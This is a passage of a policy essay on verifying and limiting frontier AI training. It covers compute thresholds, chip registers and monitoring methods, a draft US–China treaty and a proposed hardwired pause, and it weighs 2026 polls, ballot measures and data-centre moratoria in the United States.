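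Thresholds use training compute as a sign of danger, but better algorithms make it a less reliable one. If efficiency at the frontier rises 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in two and a half years. At the 1.5-fold rate they give for small models, the same change would take almost six years.

Distillation weakens it further, because a small model can gain some of a large one's abilities without a second large training run. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million.

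*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concentrates on inference. A finished model can do more if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem, or has access to tools and a lasting memory. None of this adds to its training compute, and the American and European thresholds do not count it. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer made up the difference with inference. The hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, but the general effect is well established. Ansari also cites Hooker's argument that risk does not rise steadily with training compute. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, which is consistent with this.

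Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Heim and colleagues. That is below even the lower threshold that the 2023 order set for biological models. AlphaFold 2 is a valuable scientific tool, but a harmful biological model could be just as small. A threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover many harmless ones.

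Changing the threshold cannot solve all of these problems. There is a case for raising it, because more ordinary models will exceed 10^25 FLOP as chips improve, but also for lowering it, because more dangerous capabilities will fall below that level as algorithms improve.

Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, used to select a small number of models whose danger should then be assessed by testing what they can do. Ansari accepts thresholds for this purpose and objects only to relying on them alone. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has no model to test. Sastry and colleagues think acting this early is important because people can steal or share a finished model and run copies on relatively few chips.

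Such a filter is most useful for new dangers. Heim and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep coming from the few developers with the most compute, as long as larger training runs still bring improvements. A new dangerous ability should then usually appear first in a model well above the threshold, giving regulators some warning before models trained with less compute acquire it. That warning may be short, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months, while algorithmic progress alone would take two and a half years to reduce the compute required tenfold.

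This defence works well for thresholds that lead to compulsory tests, but less well for those that lead mainly to published plans. A filter also needs a way to catch the models it misses. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it would first have to notice them.

The criticism applies less to a register of data centres than to thresholds for training runs. Large-scale distillation, serving a model to millions of users and letting it reason for hours all require chips, so the cluster reports required in 2023 would have recorded that capacity however the owner used it. They would also have counted the chips developers use for experiments, most of which never contribute to the training compute of a released model. A list of the largest clusters could help spies and saboteurs, but Epoch AI already publishes the locations of sites with nearly half the world's AI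 compute. A government register would add the sites that outsiders have missed and, if owners had to name their customers, the developers who use the sites.

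## Engineering tests: checking what chips are used for

A register of clusters would show where the chips are, but to enforce a limit on training, a government would also have to know what they are used for, which is hard to see from outside. A data centre used to answer customers' questions has the same cooling fans, substation and heavy power demand as one used to train a forbidden model. The owner can also switch between the two uses in software, which satellite photographs would not show.

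In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 of the many methods engineers have proposed for checking what chips are used for. In the table, "deployable" methods already have working systems, "near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, and methods marked "requires R&D" have no working prototype.

| Method | What it could establish or prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Deployable |
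| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Classifying work from power and activity readings | Whether a chip is training a model | Deployable with honest operators, otherwise near-term |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the owner described the run truthfully | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences built into chips | Unauthorised use | Requires R&D |
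| Joint cryptographic approval of each large run | Training that one party objects to | Speculative |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most, Ansari concludes, are also the least mature.

### Inspectors and location checks

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and see how the servers connect to each other. One good precedent, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But inspection takes a lot of labour, and counting servers is not enough. In the South-East Asian smuggling case, staff allegedly showed an American officer dummy servers.

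An inspector can count chips without learning what they have computed. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit for recording how chips are used. During training, software on the chip would regularly save the model's weights and compute a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change at all. The owner would later supply the data and settings that led from one saved version to the next. Inspectors would repeat some of those steps on a computer that both sides trusted, and a false account would produce the wrong weights. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

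Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area down. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

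The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks to catch smuggling. It reports that Nvidia agrees it can do these checks in software, and notes that sites with no outside connection could have periodic audits instead. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Bill Foster suggests an even simpler device, a locked-down iPhone wired into the data centre's network, since satellites can already locate the phone to within about 100 metres.

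Opponents compare such checks to the Clipper Chip, a classified American programme for reading private communications. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software cannot detect what a chip is computing. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means that a location check cannot show whether a chip in Texas is training a model, even though it can show that a chip has left Malaysia for China.

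### Telling training from inference

Running a model takes one pass through its weights for each piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, and the chip's power and memory use change over time in a different pattern.

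According to Ansari, earlier classifiers could recognise training with about 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reported a test in which training was deliberately disguised. The test used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. These readings do not reveal the model's weights or data, and collecting them does not slow the chip.

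Rahman and Tajdari's data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They built a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of many decision trees, and gave it half a minute of readings at a time.

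| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all kinds of work | 98.2 per cent |
| Training that the classifier recognised | 98.9 per cent |
| Other work that it mistook for training | 3.06 per cent |
| Accuracy on disguises it had not seen before, on average | 95.2 per cent |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises spread over several chips | at least 99.6 per cent |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version | 43 to 87 per cent |

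Much of this success comes from five rounds in which Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The original version, trained only on undisguised work, missed one kind of disguise every time. The 43 per cent figure is for light fine-tuning mixed with a lot of inference. Such fine-tuning is less worrying than a hidden frontier run because it changes only a small part of an existing model.

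False alarms could be a problem in a real data centre. If 100,000 chips were doing only permitted work, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that stayed flagged together for days. But if one customer's legitimate work resembled training, the same chips would be flagged continually until someone investigated. The tests did not include a model serving many users at once, which is the main business of a commercial data centre, so the rate of false alarms there is unknown.

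Rahman and Tajdari also tested no more than eight chips together, all made by Nvidia. They assumed the readings were genuine, although an owner who controls a site's software could send false ones. A working system would need readings that the owner cannot alter, a signed channel to the inspectors and protection for the monitoring software. Separate power meters would help. In tests on a desktop computer, a meter at the wall socket picked up activity elsewhere in the machine that did not show up in the GPU's own readings.

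They expect defenders to keep the advantage because nobody can train a model without using the energy. This is true for a fixed amount of text, but a data centre that handled three times as many customer requests would use about as much energy as one that trained a model. An inspector would therefore also need to know the pattern of use or have an independent count of the requests.

### Chips that cannot train

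Governments could avoid much of this monitoring by allowing only chips that cannot train new models. Taalas, a Toronto company, already sells something close to this. Its HC1 chip has a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently fixed in its circuits. The chip cannot load another model, though it accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour and would have to be trained on other hardware. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200. The Next Platform (2026) reported in February that Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on research and development before launch.

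Llama 3.1 8B is far smaller than a frontier model, and a larger model would need many such chips. Nvidia's inference system, the Groq 3, has a similar limitation. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it is already in production, but that a model with 31 billion weights needs about 62 of its chips because each has so little memory. Nvidia chose this design for speed, so any obstacle to training is a side effect that an agreement could not simply rely on.

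Ordinary AI chips could instead need a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ansari cites estimates that such hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same system, and proposes slowing only the dangerous work.

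### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these methods in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Rahman does. In November 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will to do so.

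The draft limits each training run by its total compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers disclose code and data, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
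| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would apply to models well below today's frontier.

Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of every chip's type and location, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to match the training limits. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

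Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. They could install cameras and meters, and rerun some of the declared work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Owners might also have to connect their chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than inference because training normally needs much more communication between chips. But this restriction is becoming less useful. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

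If inspectors could not be confident about a site, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Barnett adds that countries could first demand to see everything the chips run. The less reliable the technical checks are, the more secrecy or business members of an agreement would lose.

The plan's weakest point is finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that detection would fail before the other controls did. Their paper *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that governments could enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat more if owners hide their sites. The draft's limit of 16 is about 600 times lower. Below the size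 that satellites can detect reliably, governments would depend mainly on sales records, informants and each other's honesty.

Better algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22, and 16 chips could finish it in a week. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. Monitoring chips would do little to enforce this ban because, according to an analysis that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less compute than eight H100s provide.

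The draft also depends on inference being fairly harmless. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. A year later, Anthropic's models were completing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. A classifier that detects only training would not flag a data centre where models were doing AI research through inference.

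### The hardwired pause

A more recent plan, a "hardwired" pause, would change the chips themselves. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make inference-only chips that run only approved models. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) summarises the paper describing this plan, which he wrote with a team of 26 researchers. Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns about AI risks.

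Two of the co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The pause would last about ten years, and they assume that the United States and China both want it, provided each can check on the other. Until the new chips were ready, governments would register existing ones and verify that nobody was training AI on them. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development. Once the new chips were ready, the old ones would go out of use, except perhaps in internationally governed "scientific preserves", an idea that Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen mention in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

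Unlike a freeze on all chips, the plan would let the AI industry keep growing by serving customers. It would also shrink the number of chips that can train models, which would avoid the danger in Gan's model that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as chips accumulate. Chips with a fixed model would become a better investment too, whereas few companies want to build a model into hardware now because new models replace old ones so quickly. However, if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the chips' owners might have to replace them to remove it.

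### Whether governments could find 99.9 per cent of chips

Krueger writes that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips, but does not show the calculation in his article. Fithian explained to Nautilus that AI chips are expensive equipment with a long paper trail. Manufacturers record production, sellers record sales, and businesses report the chips to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions.

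This is a good argument that governments could find nearly all the chips whose owners have nothing to hide, but it doesn't establish a figure as high as 99.9 per cent. Public information links about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute to a named company, and tax records would certainly raise that share. But Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up between 1.4 and 8 per cent of the world total. Those chips also had paperwork, some of it false. To reach 99.9 per cent, China's government would have to find and declare almost all of them. It might do so if it wanted the pause, but the United States would need a way to confirm that it had.

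The difference between finding 98.5 per cent of chips, the AI Futures Project's estimate, and finding 99.9 per cent matters much more than it looks. Fithian thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, like those in the first building there, the run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how long the same run would take on the chips governments failed to find, out of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

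| Share of chips found | Chips not found (H100-equivalents) | Time to repeat the run |
|---|---|---|
| 78 per cent (linked to a company by public information) | 4.5 million | 7 to 10 days |
| 98.5 per cent (AI Futures Project) | 300,000 | 3 to 5 months |
| 99.9 per cent (Krueger and co-authors) | 20,000 | 4 to 6 years |

These times assume that one developer has all the missing chips in a single cluster. In reality, the chips would belong to many owners. Anyone who gathered 300,000 of them in one place would need a site that satellites could easily spot, though a cluster of 20,000 would be easier to hide.

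Better algorithms would shorten all of these times. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer who waited two years and then started training on 20,000 hidden chips could match GPT-6 Astra in about six to eight months. That model would be old by current standards, and the hidden chips would be wearing out. But the co-authors acknowledge in Mint that the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient, so even finding 99.9 per cent of the chips would not guarantee a decade-long pause.

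### Surveillance and concentrated power

Whoever ran such a system would have great power over AI and, indirectly, over the people who use it. Under the draft treaty, an executive council would appoint the head of the inspectorate and approve surprise inspections, and might be able to disable chips remotely. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Ansari expects many governments to reject remote switches because a foreign power could use one against them in an unrelated dispute.

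Others worry about their own computers. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a future society might modify the chips in phones and laptops so they could not train AI. One reader replied that he already chose his hardware and software to avoid such restrictions and did not want governments to add more.

Supporters can reply that governments already control dangerous products, such as strong painkillers, without watching everyone. Governments license the factories that make morphine and the pharmacies that dispense it, and require records of each shipment, while patients still get their medicine. The same approach suits AI chips well, because only a few companies make them and hardly any individuals own 16 H100s. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used also reveal less than a prescription, which names the patient and the drug.

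The comparison is fair for a register of large clusters but weaker for the ban on research. Regulators also license research on morphine, which requires a supply of the drug. Much AI research needs only a handful of chips, so inspectors would have to watch the researchers. Scher's list of 28 possible methods includes software that monitors employees' computers, interviews, lie detectors and sting operations, though he warns that some may prove undesirable. The number of people involved is probably in the tens of thousands, but it could reach tens of millions if inspectors had to include every software engineer.

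Licensing medicines also spreads power more widely than controlling chips would. Each country has its own regulator, and no government can switch off another country's hospitals. Inference-only chips would need no remote switch, but someone would still have to decide which models they could run throughout their working life. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, though nobody has designed this in detail. Power would also be concentrated without any controls, since five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

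The surveillance a pause requires also depends on how long it lasts. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, governments can concentrate on companies that own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect that, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, only a "draconian" system could last more than a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. For a longer pause, governments would have to monitor AI researchers from the start or restrict personal computers later.

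## Polls, votes and moratoria on new data centres

Governments can stop the construction of data centres by refusing permits, which requires no inspectors or special chips. In 2026 moratoria on new data centres became a popular cause in the United States, though most of the officials and voters who supported them gave reasons other than catastrophic AI risk.

### Bills and orders

Catastrophic risk is most prominent in the federal bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begins with warnings from business leaders and from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out".

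The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including sites already under construction, until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to review AI products before release to make sure they did not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Other conditions concern job losses, the distribution of AI companies' wealth, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union labour. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

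The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports would not have to list each site's chip count or customers, so they would not give regulators the register of clusters needed for rules on AI development.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. In her office's statement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) found little support for the bill in Congress, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium too.

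Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have blocked new data centres above 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). By June, legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoria, with thresholds from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma. The institute links these bills to concerns about energy, water, noise and air pollution.

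On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on new data centres above 20 MW. Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on 14 July, pausing state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the legislature's bill. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, though Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

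Local permits and applications that were already complete can go ahead, and sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing are exempt, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. King (2026) reported in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* that Hochul said she wanted to protect the environment and electricity customers. She cited AI only as a source of demand for power, so the study will not produce any rules on dangerous models.

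### The November votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures about data centres. Krueger cites a count in which 40 of 41 went against the industry. Other counts are slightly higher, probably because trackers included different measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* lists 45, and Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* lists 47, of which 44 passed. In all three counts, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there only rejected a requirement to hold public hearings on large industrial projects.

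Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres outright, with about three-quarters in favour. Other places limited energy use or required officials to get public approval for each project. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). That ban would not apply to a frontier training site with cooling efficient enough to stay under the limit.

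Across the country, 77 per cent of 265,967 votes were for restrictions, an average of fewer than 6,000 votes per measure. The places that voted were also far from a random sample. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of them. People are most likely to organise such a vote where many of their neighbours already oppose a project.

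Local bans have so far had little effect on the supply of compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts, so the two figures roughly agree.

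The elections for governor may matter more. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium. Abbott had already announced a halt to new permits, but Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a campaign group had found the state was still issuing some. Texas has so much of the planned construction that a year's halt there could delay a frontier developer by as much as two or three months.

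### What the polls asked

Most polls on data centres measure whether people would accept one nearby. For *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used almost the same words, as did a Fox News poll described in *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026). Respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) could also answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did. Heatmap Pro, whose results appear in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), asked about a data centre near where people live.

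| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 71 per cent |
| University of Virginia | Published in June | more than 3,200 adults | 65 per cent |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61 per cent |
| Fox News | July | 1,003 voters | 70 per cent |
| Heatmap Pro | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | 75 per cent |

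Heatmap Pro's polling shows the trend most clearly because it has asked the same question four times. Opposition rose from 42 per cent in August 2025 to 51 per cent in February 2026, 71 per cent in May and 75 per cent in August. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern, a Milltown poll in which only 34 per cent of respondents opposed a data centre near their home and 38 per cent supported one. Yet 49 per cent wanted a moratorium on new construction and 16 per cent were against it. VanderHart (2026) reported a DHM Research poll in which two-thirds of Oregon voters supported temporarily blocking new data centres for AI.

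In April, Gallup also asked members of its online panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resources such as water and electricity, 22 per cent mentioned local quality of life and 16 per cent mentioned pollution. Fourteen per cent said they disliked or distrusted AI, and 12 per cent worried that it would replace workers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. In the University of Virginia survey, the most common words in opponents' answers were "water", "resources" and "environment".

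Fewer polls ask about stopping AI itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Krueger cites polls from September 2026 as evidence that Americans of all political views favour a pause. He adds that most, including 70 per cent of Democrats, would want American companies to stop even if China did not.

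People who support restrictions do not necessarily fear a catastrophe. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported six AI policies, including giving citizens a say over data centres, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made those risks fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

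### What opponents want

Krueger reads the November votes as part of a demand to pause AI development. He thinks voters were objecting to more than power bills and nearby buildings, and that a moratorium on data centres alone would not give them what they want. He bases this on the ballot results, the success of candidates who backed moratoria and the polls on pausing AI.

Masley, writing before the election, concluded that people were mostly worried about the data centres themselves. Only 14 to 27 per cent of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how far Gallup's two AI categories overlap. Masley thinks years of news stories about water and electricity explain the backlash better than hidden fears about AI. He admits that this conclusion is convenient for him, since he has long disputed those stories, and he has retracted one piece of evidence, a survey result on water recycling that he had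 misread.

The Annenberg surveys come closest to testing the two explanations against each other. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent. The share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly (42 to 39 per cent), and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds, so a growing fear of AI cannot explain the rise. Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centres almost as often (60 per cent compared with 64).

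Americans' views of data centres' local effects did worsen. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports Pew surveys in which the share of adults who called data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 per cent in January to 54 per cent in the summer. The share who thought they were bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30 to 49 per cent. The second survey ran from 20 July to 9 August and had 10,548 respondents.

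Records of local meetings show much the same concerns. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* (2026) collected 10,202 public comments to 417 local governments, of which 90.5 per cent were opposed. Water came up in 36 per cent of comments and AI in 21 per cent. The AI figure probably understates concern about AI, because residents have reason to raise objections that a planning board can act on. A town may be able to reject a site because of its noise, but it could hardly do so because someone might train a dangerous model there.

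Opponents and undecided people in the University of Virginia survey also reported what tax rebate would persuade them to support a local data centre. The median answer was $10,000, and about 22 per cent would not accept less than $1 million. Someone who thought a data centre would noticeably raise the chance of human extinction would be unlikely to accept $10,000, although someone who feared AI might also reason that one more site made no difference.

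Some of the evidence favours Krueger. In the Milltown poll, only 8 per cent of people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, and more people wanted a general moratorium than opposed a data centre in their own area. This suggests that much of the opposition is not purely local. When the University of Virginia researchers asked about five possible influences, including AI development, nearly 80 per cent of opponents said they had considered all five, so people who do not mention AI unprompted may still care about it. Masley himself notes that AI data centres are less popular than ordinary ones, though their size could explain some of this.

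In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent considered them a major factor. According to Engadget, the poll asked about the two together, so the results can't separate concern about one from concern about the other. Krueger also points to a series of cyberattacks that autumn, which may have changed opinion since the summer surveys.

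Masley's explanation of the opposition to data centres fits the evidence better. Krueger has good reason to think a pause on AI is popular, but separate polls about a pause support him much better than the ballot measures do. Most of the worries about AI that people raise unprompted are also about jobs or general distrust. Few voters expressed a wish to prevent an AI catastrophe, so politicians who treat the November results as a mandate to do so are misreading them.

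### Whether a moratorium would make AI safer

A halt to new data centres could make AI safer even if its supporters wanted it for other reasons. People who support a halt because of AI risk emphasise that governments can impose one now. Hochul, for example, needed only her authority over state permits.

Some supporters add that if every country stopped building data centres, the race to accumulate compute would end. They hope that an American halt would persuade other governments that the danger is serious. Developers could still improve their algorithms, so progress would slow rather than stop, but the stock of chips would not grow during a later pause on research.

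Critics doubt that other countries would follow. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute says the federal bill might as well be called the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, expects developers to build elsewhere. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she cites Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Construction continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser also fears that the United States would lose influence over sites that moved abroad.

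Developers can also move projects within the United States. When a project met opposition in Memphis, its developer moved it across the state line to Mississippi, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. AI Now cites this as a reason for a national moratorium, which it supports mainly to protect residents from pollution and higher bills.

The federal bill's ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws answers much of the objection about relocation. Few if any countries have laws on all the subjects the bill lists, from job losses to union labour, so the ban would at first stop nearly all these exports. Purser objects that this would use American influence to impose domestic priorities on other countries, when that influence could help secure an agreement on AI safety. Sanders could meet that objection by making exports depend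 only on safety rules. Masley also says a national moratorium with strict export controls is the main case in which he could be wrong about the backlash's value for safety.

A halt aimed at large sites might also encourage smaller ones. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for projects of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt sites face delays. New York's 50 MW threshold would not cover projects of that size. Masley worries that scattering chips across smaller sites would make frontier training harder to locate.

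Masley also expects that a halt would restrict public use of AI more than training, so people would know less about what the newest models can do. This is plausible if the shortage of chips is small, but a large shortage would slow research too.

Critics also object to AI safety campaigners allying with other opponents of data centres. Masley thinks many popular claims about data centres are wrong or misleading, such as the claim that they have raised household electricity bills by 267 per cent. That figure came from wholesale prices at a single point on the grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. If campaigners against AI risk repeated such claims, people who discovered the errors might dismiss their other warnings too. Masley also thinks stories about wasteful chatbots encourage the belief that AI is useless, which makes it harder to persuade people that it could be dangerously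 capable. Purser adds that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties.

One reader replied to Purser that political movements normally combine people with different motives, as the campaign for more housing does with property developers, young renters and socialists. A joint bill could introduce people who worry about jobs or the environment to the risks of advanced AI. The reply is fair as long as each group makes arguments it believes. Campaigners can support a neighbour's complaint about gas turbines, which Masley also takes seriously in Memphis, without repeating a false figure about electricity bills. A moratorium also has some support on the right. Republican Governor Kelly Ayotte adopted the call for one in New Hampshire and won re-election.

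The remaining worry is that moratoria will take the place of rules on AI models. Masley suspects that voters see a ban on data centres as the toughest position a politician can take, so a politician who supports one may get credit for dealing with AI and have little reason to do more. Purser would rather see Congress tighten chip export controls, protect whistleblowers and give a federal institute the power to test frontier models.

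The politicians most involved have so far shown little sign of this trade-off. New York's legislature passed its bill on frontier models in 2025, a year before its moratorium. Sanders made government review of AI products a condition for ending the federal halt, and in September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. The risk seems greater for officials who have promised only to stop construction. Governors and members of Congress, unlike town councils, can regulate frontier models, but most of those who won in November on a promise to halt data centres have not yet shown whether they will.
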